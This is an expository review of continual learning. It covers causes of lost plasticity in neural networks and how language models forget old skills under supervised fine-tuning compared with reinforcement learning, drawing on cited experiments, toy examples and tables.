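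Joudaki and colleagues prove that if a set of units is inactive on all the inputs the network encounters, gradient descent can never change those units' incoming weights. A new task can still reactivate a unit by supplying different inputs. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −2 is inactive on the input (1, 1) but active on (1, 0). Dohare and colleagues argue that on Permuted MNIST, a dead unit in the first layer stays dead forever because pixel values are never negative. That is true if all the unit's weights and its bias are negative, but if the signs are mixed, a new arrangement of the pixels can reactivate it.

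Duplicate units form a second trap. If two hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same thing and receive the same gradient, so every update leaves them identical. Joudaki and colleagues show that groups of units can remain copies of one another even when their individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of those weights match. The result covers plain gradient descent, versions with momentum, and Adam, the most common optimizer for deep networks. To test it, they enlarged trained networks by copying units, and under ordinary training the enlarged networks kept behaving like the small ones they came from. In simple networks, one step with random noise 1% the size of the gradient began to separate the copies. A vision transformer also escaped the trap after a small disturbance, but did not move far from it.

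These theorems explain why a network in such a state stays there, but they do not prove that ordinary training leads to it. For that, Joudaki and colleagues offer an argument based on another theorem. It assumes normally distributed inputs and shows that passing features through a nonlinear layer makes them more diverse unless every pair is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. A layer whose features have stopped becoming more diverse should therefore contain uncorrelated features and copies. They add that late training tends to compress features into a few directions, which helps on the current task. In their experiments with four kinds of network on 40 tasks from Tiny ImageNet, dead or duplicate units accumulated as training accuracy fell. This result is only a correlation. Real networks also contain near-copies rather than exact ones, and whether near-copies drift together or apart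 is an open question.

The remedy is therefore to add randomness. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* goes further and shows that, for a single unit, resets are necessary when an adversary picks the new target after seeing the unit's weights. This result is limited to that setting, and on the ImageNet sequence a penalty on large weights kept the network learning for 5,000 tasks without resets.

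Joudaki and colleagues also recommend normalization layers, which rescale a layer's values so that units rarely become inactive. Dohare and colleagues found that an online form of normalization made the loss of plasticity worse, but the two findings may not conflict. Normalization helped at first in their experiment too, and the decline came later in a run many times longer than 40 tasks. Their CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity even though it used batch normalization.

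### Growing weights

Weights tend to grow during long training, and large weights can slow learning because they can give the loss very uneven curvature. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Gradient descent becomes unstable in the steep direction unless the step size is below 0.02, and a step that small removes less than 2% of the error in the flat direction.

The natural remedy is L2 regularization, which here means a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. The penalty of the same name for preventing forgetting pulls weights towards their values after the previous task. Shrink and Perturb combines the pull towards zero with small random changes to all the weights. Dohare and colleagues tested both remedies on Permuted MNIST, along with two standard deep learning tools, Adam and dropout, the second of which switches off random units during training. They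 measured the loss of plasticity and three suspected causes of it. The effective rank in the table measures how many independent features a layer provides.

| Method | Weight growth | Dead units | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity, against plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | stops | keep increasing | lower | smaller |
| Shrink and Perturb | stops | fewer | lower | almost none |
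| Dropout | similar | similar | similar | larger |
| Adam | similar | about 60% | much lower | much larger |

Networks trained with Adam lost far more plasticity than those with plain training, although their weights grew about as much, so weight growth cannot be the whole explanation. Dropout worsened the loss of plasticity without changing any of the three measures, which suggests at least one further cause. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* likewise argues that there are two contrasting types of plasticity loss.

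Weights can also be too small. In the constant-friction walking task, the penalty on large weights slowed the decline but shrank the weights so much that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

### Lost rank and lost curvature

Effective rank equals the number of features when all are independent and equally strong. If one of four features accounts for 97% of the total strength and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A network in that state has few strong features to use when it starts its next task.

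In the table, the two methods that preserved plasticity best had lower rank than plain training, so low rank does not necessarily mean that a network has lost plasticity. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that high rank does not guarantee plasticity either. They measure plasticity as the fraction of a network's current loss that a given number of gradient steps on the new task removes, and they construct networks with nearly full rank for which this fraction is zero.

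One example that fits Wang and colleagues' theorem has 100 possible inputs. The hidden units respond separately to the first 98 and not at all to the last two, so the effective rank is 98. The output weights are all zero. In the new task, the right answer is 0 for the first 98 inputs, 1 for the next and −1 for the last. The network already outputs 0 for every input, so it is wrong only on the last two, and because no hidden unit responds to them, every gradient is zero. A wide enough network with random hidden weights would, with high probability, remove almost all of the loss in a single step. Wang and colleagues also prove their result for the neural tangent kernel, whose rank counts the ways in which small weight changes can alter the predictions. They describe the constructions as deliberately stylised, but the constructions refute the idea that plasticity can be certified without looking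 at the labels.

Curvature is also an imperfect guide to whether a network can still learn. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that networks fail on a new task after most directions of meaningful curvature have disappeared from the loss at the start of that task. For a linearised ReLU network, they derived how many such directions successful training requires. In deep networks, they showed that the collapse precedes the failure, which suggests but does not establish that it is the cause. In the example with 100 inputs, the network learns nothing even though the loss curves in 98 directions.

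Wang and colleagues' own measure, optimization readiness, combines the strength of the gradient on the new task with its reliability from one batch of data to the next. A standard inequality shows why both matter. If g is the true gradient, σ² the variance of its estimate, and β the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, then a step of size η lowers the loss on average by at least

η‖g‖² − ½βη²(‖g‖² + σ²).

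With ‖g‖ = 1, β = 1 and η = 0.1, this is 0.05 when σ² is 9 and zero when σ² is 19. Wang and colleagues prove that optimization readiness is a lower bound on the improvement from one step. In their experiments, it was more reliable than measures that ignore the labels at ranking saved copies of a network by how well they would learn. But it requires labelled data from the new task, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how the network will cope with a task that is still unknown.

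All of these causes involve features that change during training. Joudaki and colleagues therefore treat loss of plasticity as a problem of feature learning, which lazy networks avoid.

### Must stability and plasticity trade off?

Networks trained with plain gradient descent lose plasticity even though nothing in the method protects old tasks, so the loss is not a consequence of remembering. Whether remembering old tasks conflicts in principle with staying able to learn new ones depends on the tasks and the size of the model.

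Learning new tasks and retaining old ones need not conflict when one setting of the weights solves every task and the model has spare capacity. For example, the two-weight learner that recorded its first task's solution line could fit the second task without doing worse on the first. The spare capacity has to include memory, as Chen and colleagues' bound shows.

Contradictory tasks make the conflict unavoidable. Suppose two tasks have the same input, 1, but the correct answer is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one. A model with weight w has a squared error of w² on the old task and (1 − w)² on the new one. To bring the new task's error down to 0.01, any algorithm training this model must set w to at least 0.9, which makes the old task's error at least 0.81.

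Tasks that one model can solve together may contradict each other in a smaller model. The two-weight model's tasks are to output 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for the input (1, 1). A model with only one weight, which predicts w(x₁ + x₂), needs w = 1 for the first task and w = 0 for the second. Adding a second weight removes the conflict. If two tasks require different outputs for the same input, adding an input that identifies the task would also remove the conflict.

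Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with unlimited resources could store all the data and train a separate model for each task. They therefore treat scalability as a third goal beside stability and plasticity. In practice, the trade-off depends largely on how much memory and computation the learner may use.

### A world larger than any learner

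Some researchers think such limits should define the whole subject. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for any learner to model in full. They argue that a learner should therefore keep tracking the part it is currently dealing with rather than try to memorise everything. On this view, forgetting something is a fault only if the learner would have used it again, but loss of plasticity is always serious because tracking requires the ability to change.

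A toy example supports this view. A learner can store only one number and has to predict the temperature, which alternates forever between 15° for 100 steps in one room and 25° for 100 steps in another. The best fixed prediction is 20°, with a squared error of 25 at every step. A learner that always predicts the last temperature it saw has a squared error of 100 at each change of room and zero otherwise, for an average of 1. Its average error is 25 times lower than that of the best fixed prediction, even though it completely forgets each room on entering the next.

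This picture fits the definition of continual reinforcement learning that David Abel and others gave in 2023. As Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a problem is continual if the best agents must keep learning indefinitely. The definition does not mention tasks or forgetting. In the example, the best learner that can store only one number never stops adjusting it. A learner that could store two numbers and recognise the rooms would have nothing left to learn after visiting both. Whether a world poses a continual problem can therefore depend on the size of the agent.

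*To Retain or to Adapt?*, from July 2026, examines when retaining past knowledge lowers a learner's average error over its lifetime. It compares two extremes with equal computation per step: training jointly on all the data so far, and starting afresh at each task with only current data. Starting afresh gives higher error at first, but joint training may settle on a compromise that suits the current task less well.

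Suppose that a fresh start adds 0.3 to the error at each of the first 200 steps, or 60 in total, and that joint training has no such warm-up but settles at an error 0.02 higher. Their total errors are equal when a task lasts 60/0.02 = 3,000 steps, and the fresh start has the lower total on longer tasks. The paper proves that such a critical duration exists whenever both learners converge and joint training settles at a worse solution on average.

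The table gives average performance over the learner's lifetime, in percent.

| Benchmark | Fresh start | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes of photographs, changing gradually from 2004 to 2014 | 46.5 | 68.1 |
| Five unrelated image datasets | 47.0 | 43.0 |
| Ten robot-arm tasks (success rate) | 51.4 | 27.4 |

Joint training was far better when the tasks changed slowly. On the photographs, its lead shrank from 21.6 points to about 10 when each task lasted four times as long, but it always stayed ahead because the old photographs did not conflict with the new ones.

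For quadratic losses, the paper also works out how much past data a learner should use. If the best weights for successive tasks stay within a fixed region, the learner should use all its past data. If they move steadily in one direction, it should use only the current task. If they wander at random, the best window lies in between and depends on how long tasks last. In simulations, the ideal window was 173 tasks when each lasted a single step, 17 when each lasted 10 steps, and one when each lasted 1,000 steps. A window that suits one pattern of change can be wrong for another, so the learner has to know how its tasks change in order to choose.

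### When old skills have to stay

Average lifetime error barely reflects rare but severe harm. Suppose snow makes up 1% of a pedestrian detector's working life, and the detector forgets what it learned about snow before each winter. If it then misses half the pedestrians during the first tenth of the snowy period, its average error rises by only 0.05 percentage points. This would have little effect on the tracking objective, even though the missed detections could kill people. *To Retain or to Adapt?* limits its claims to real-time performance and accepts that joint training remains the right standard where memory matters more.

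A supporter of the big world view could answer that the loss should count dangerous errors more heavily, which would make remembering snow worthwhile. This works only for dangers the designer has thought of. Keeping old skills can protect against the others, and tests on old tasks check whether the network still has those skills.

Meinert and colleagues ask that an agent both remember old tasks and learn new ones, within declared limits on storage and computation. Without these requirements, an agent can look stable by refusing to learn, replaying its entire past, or adding a new model for every task. They list ten properties that a continually learning agent should have, and know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

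Remedies for loss of plasticity can damage old skills. Continual backpropagation scores each unit's utility by its recent activity. A unit that is inactive for 500 steps keeps less than 1% of its utility score, so a unit that serves only an old task becomes one of the first candidates for replacement. This did no harm in the CIFAR-100 experiment because the network kept training on the old classes. A system that must keep its skills would have to replay enough old examples to keep the relevant units active, or exempt those units from replacement and accept that fewer remain for new tasks.

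## Forgetting in large language models and how far the theory predicts it

Developers routinely train large language models in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. In later stages, each with its own data, it learns to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Any of these later stages can damage what the model learned before. According to Hou and colleagues, Luo and others found that forgetting during instruction training got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights.

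### Two ways to fine-tune a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It answers a prompt by sampling one token after another from these probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers, and gradient descent makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

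Training data is on-policy when the current version of the model generated it. Reinforcement learning normally uses such data, while supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers from people or another model.

Nobody can list all the old tasks of a model that trained on much of the internet. Researchers therefore test the model on benchmarks unrelated to the new task, before and after fine-tuning, and report the average fall in accuracy. This average misses any skill the benchmarks do not test. It also counts a skill as lost when the model still has the knowledge but answers in the wrong format.

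### Old and new behaviour as a mixture

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a mixture of old and new behaviour, where β is the model's current share of the old behaviour and α is the share it should ideally keep. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reduce a Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), which is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, supervised fine-tuning samples from the target and so reduces the forward divergence, KL(target‖model). Reinforcement learning samples from the model and reduces the reverse divergence, KL(model‖target).

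If the old and new behaviours do not overlap and the model already describes both correctly, supervised fine-tuning on new data alone has the loss log(1/(1 − β)), where β is the share of probability the model gives to the old behaviour. The loss is 1.61 when β is 0.8, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and zero only when the old behaviour is gone. Because the training data contain no old outputs, any probability left on them raises the loss. The old share eventually falls only about as fast as 1/t with training time t, so a short run can end well before the old behaviour disappears.

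The reverse divergence gives the loss

β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α)),

which is zero at β = α, so the model keeps the right share of old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also bound how hard this training pulls on an old component that is already correct. If the two behaviours are bell curves with equal spread and α is one half, the target assigns an old output to the new behaviour with a probability of at most ½ exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. That is 0.30 at a distance of 2 and 0.006 at a distance of 6. The pull also grows with the distance itself, so this part of the bound is largest at δ = 2, and moderately similar behaviours are again the riskiest.

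The comparison is uneven because the theorem gives reinforcement learning a target that already contains the old behaviour, but gives supervised fine-tuning only new data. Supervised training on data in which old behaviour has a share of α would also keep that share. The justification for giving reinforcement learning this target is that it often penalises moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength b, the best possible model multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/b) and rescales. If old outputs start with a share of 0.8 and have a reward of 0, while new ones have a reward of 1, the target keeps an old share of 0.35 at b = 0.5, but less than one part in a hundred million at b = 0.05. How much old behaviour the target keeps therefore depends on the reward and the penalty. The mixture also leaves out prompts. A real model can give new answers to new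 prompts and old answers to old ones, so raising the probability of new answers need not lower that of old ones.

Replay also works differently in the two cases. In supervised fine-tuning, old data change the optimum, as the earlier mixture example showed. Under the reverse objective, replay leaves the optimum unchanged but makes it less likely that a batch contains no old behaviour. If only 1% of the model's outputs are old behaviour, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none, and the update then resembles training on new data alone. Drawing an average of 5% of each batch from old data cuts that chance to 2%. Reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same, and no weight exceeds 1.05.

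### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-weight language model, on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old tasks that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach. The reinforcement learning used GRPO on the language tasks, rewarded only success and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the language model learned a new task this way. With supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task came with clear losses on the old ones, and in mathematics even small gains brought substantial losses. The supervised trade-off looked the same at 3, 7 and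 14 billion weights.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The answers used for supervised training came from a larger Llama model. In the table, the first number is the gain on the trained task in percentage points, and the second is the average drop on the other tasks, which include tests of safety behaviour. REINFORCE is an older, simpler algorithm that does not compare answers within a group.

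| Model and method | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
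| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE often learned less, which by itself limits forgetting. That explanation does not fit GRPO, which in four of the six columns learned about as much as supervised fine-tuning or far more.

The result surprised people who knew the two divergences, because the reverse direction is usually expected to drop parts of a distribution. Chen, Razin and colleagues first simulated a model with a single bell curve. As expected, the reverse direction lost slightly more of the old behaviour for the same gain (0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the model had one curve for old behaviour and a second that could move, the forward direction lost 0.12, while the reverse direction left the old curve largely intact. The reverse direction also caused forgetting when the new target was far from the second curve's starting point. Reinforcement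 learning may therefore lose its advantage on tasks unlike anything the model can already do.

### Is it the divergence or the fresh data?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's answers on the new task, which they measure as KL(original‖fine-tuned). Developers can compute this divergence without any old data. In the language models, a curve based on it alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

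Many different models can solve the same task. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. The nearest model that is always correct keeps B and C in their old proportions, 75% to 25%, at a divergence KL(new‖original) of 0.92. A model trained on supervised data to always answer C has a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of reinforcement learning ends at the nearest solution. The proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted answers almost exactly and that the set of possible models has a shape it generally lacks for neural networks. Small gradient steps on the three probabilities would instead move the model slowly towards always answering B, at a divergence of 1.20, which is above the minimum but well below 2.30.

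They varied the divergence directly only in a toy problem. A small network learned to classify clothing and to label digits by parity, where any even digit was a correct label for an even image. After pretraining, the network should have spread its answers for even images evenly over the five correct digits. One supervised run then taught it to answer 0 for every even image, a large change that made it no more correct. Another run drew its labels from the correct digits in the proportions the network already gave them. After that run, the network had forgotten less about clothing than it did with reinforcement learning.

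In the same problem, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and the reverse divergence explained 93%, so the direction hardly mattered. Parameter changes weighted by Fisher information, the quantity that elastic weight consolidation penalises, explained 58%.

For language models, the evidence linking divergence to forgetting is only correlational, and Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.52. Their figure pools tasks whose divergences differ by a factor of hundreds, which would obscure even a close relationship. But divergence also predicted forgetting poorly within a task. They fine-tuned two small models on each of three tasks, once with the large Llama model's answers and once with correct answers from the small model's own starting version. In four of those six pairs, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. Smaller divergence goes with less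 forgetting when reinforcement learning is compared with supervised training, but it does not reliably predict which of two supervised runs will forget less.

The effect of on-policy data has better support, because both groups tested it by changing the training data or the algorithm. On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tested every combination of two features of GRPO, on-policy data and penalties for wrong answers. Models trained on-policy kept their old skills with or without the penalties, and models trained offline lost them either way. Chen, Razin and colleagues removed GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model and found little change, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions.

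They also made supervised fine-tuning gradually more on-policy. Training on answers the model had generated once, beforehand, did not prevent severe forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of every pass through the prompts, it roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training, with little or no forgetting. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of on-policy training without generating new data at every step.

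### Skills that come back

After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. Because the loss was so complete, the model may have picked up a bad habit while keeping its ability to converse.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested that idea by controlling what a model knew. They invented 200,000 people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and pretrained a new model on descriptions of 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and next to answer questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of starting the last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

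To see whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng, Cai and colleagues briefly retrained saved copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the model must still have had them. It had lost the ability to use them, which the researchers call task alignment. Scores on a benchmark of eight real tasks also sometimes fell to zero and rebounded during later training.

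The next table gives accuracy on the old questions after the model had learned the new ones to at least 99%.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 11.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% |
| Replay of generated examples | 18.9% |
| Freezing the seven lowest layers | 44.2% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% |

Among the methods without stored data, freezing the layers nearest the input helped most. In Ramasesh and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, most of the damage was in the layers near the output. Zheng, Cai and colleagues support freezing with a bound for a stack of linear layers: the more layers are updated, the more the output can change. The bound limits the size of the change but does not predict which facts the model retains.

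Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where a model recovered old facts without retraining on old data. They pretrained the model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and later declined slowly.

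They propose that questions of the same type share a component inside the network. Training on the new people moves this component towards B's list, which shifts the internal state for every old question in the same direction. A normalization layer then rescales each state to a fixed length. If the part that identifies a particular fact has length 1 and a perpendicular shift has length 3, rescaling the total to 1 shrinks the identifying part to 0.32. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift interferes with recalling them too, so training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

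Palit and colleagues tested this cause by subtracting the average change in the outputs, which eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. They repeated the test in OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion weights. Its old facts recovered during training when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shift kept helping with the new facts. Even then, deleting the single strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while deleting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

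It is unclear how much of the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning can be recovered in this way. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the arrangement of models' internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training to the same accuracy. A shift shared by all the representations would leave their relative arrangement mostly intact, so the lower figure suggests that supervised training did more than hide old skills. Briefly retraining both models on old tasks would be a better test.

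### Changing prompts or changing weights

If weight changes cause forgetting, developers might avoid it by keeping the weights fixed and changing the text the model reads. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, some that change the weights and some that change the text, mostly on Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. Within each benchmark, every method went through the same stages in the same order, with the same amount of compute per stage.

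Leaving the weights alone did not prevent forgetting. In the first sequence, the tasks were tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best version, gained almost 40% on the financial questions and lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A prompt holds little information, and rewriting it for a new task can remove instructions that helped with the previous one. Only self-distillation, in which the model from the previous stage acts as teacher for the next, ended with all three scores at or above their starting level. It minimises the forward divergence, the direction that is supposed to cause more forgetting, so this result fits the view that forgetting depends on whether the training target still contains old behaviour.

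The best method was different for other kinds of change. On updating facts that had changed on Wikipedia, GEPA learned the new facts best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without losing the unchanged facts. But it did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward is mostly noise, while self-distillation did comparatively well.

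In a last test, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training on a stronger agent's successful runs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40.0%. Both approaches can work, but this test doesn't show which is better because they used different models and different sources of experience.

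### Which predictions held

The table sets predictions from the simpler theories and from smaller networks against these experiments.

| Prediction | Evidence from language models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on new data alone removes old behaviour | Old scores fell, usually not to zero | Held in direction |
| Old data in the training mix preserve it | Replay was the best remedy for the invented biographies | Held |
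| A penalty that treats each weight separately protects poorly | Elastic weight consolidation added about 2 points | Held in one test |
| Reinforcement learning retains old behaviour because a penalty keeps it in the target | Retention survived without the penalty | Effect held, explanation failed |
| Without old data, lost behaviour does not return | Recall of old facts partly recovered | Failed |
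| Most damage occurs near the output | Freezing the lowest layers helped | Did not carry over |
| Forgetting fades as tasks recur or arrive in random order | Short sequences in one fixed order | Not tested |
| Drift shrinks exponentially as behaviours grow apart | No measurement of their separation | Not tested |

The first untested prediction is the main result of the linear theory. The theory's central assumption is that one setting of the weights can solve all the tasks. This is probably true of a large model, because the task is usually clear from the prompt. Testing the predicted rate would mean fine-tuning on dozens of tasks in cyclic and random orders and plotting forgetting against the number of fits, but the sequences above have only two to eight stages. Researchers would also need to know whether pretrained weights start as close to a joint solution as the convergence theorem for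 deep networks requires.

The exact effect of replay is another gap. The mixture theory predicts what share of old behaviour survives, whereas the biography experiment measured accuracy.

### Do developers need guarantees?

A developer may object that none of this matters much in practice, because a theorem about a learner with no access to its past data describes a situation that sensible engineers avoid. Anyone who has the old data can retrain on it or replay it. Hou and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim and others in which raising the learning rate again and replaying a small amount of old text let models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learn new collections with almost no loss of performance on the old one. Developers can also keep facts about users in notes outside the weights, where they can inspect, correct or delete each record.

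Retraining a model from scratch whenever new data arrive takes far more computation than replaying some of the old data. Suppose the pretraining data are a thousand times as large as a week's new data. Retraining from scratch every week for a year then means training on about 53,000 weeks' worth of data, compared with 52 for the new data alone and 104 for replaying one old example with each new one. Replay is clearly practical for whoever holds the old data. But a company that adapts someone else's model usually lacks its pretraining data, and has to rely on public substitutes or the model's own outputs.

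Privacy complicates every option. A replay store may hold personal records that a company has promised to delete. Discarding those records after training does not remove their influence on the model, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that tracing or deleting one record is much harder once its effects are spread across the weights. Both are easier with external notes, though deletion takes more work as the store grows and summaries copy details from one record into another.

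Notes are not fully reliable either. A record can stay in storage but rank so low in search results that the agent never sees it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. Outdated and contradictory notes can make answers worse. The memory bound of Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng applies to notes too, so in the worst case the store must keep growing. Storage is cheap enough that this growth is rarely a problem, but finding the right note in a growing store is harder.

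The objection is mostly right for a company that fine-tunes a model once for a narrow job. The company can test the old skills it cares about and keep the original weights to restore if something breaks. A service that updates its model every week from users' conversations, however, cannot list every skill it might damage, and restoring an old copy discards everything the model has learned since. A guarantee would be most useful there, but existing theorems do not provide one for such a model.
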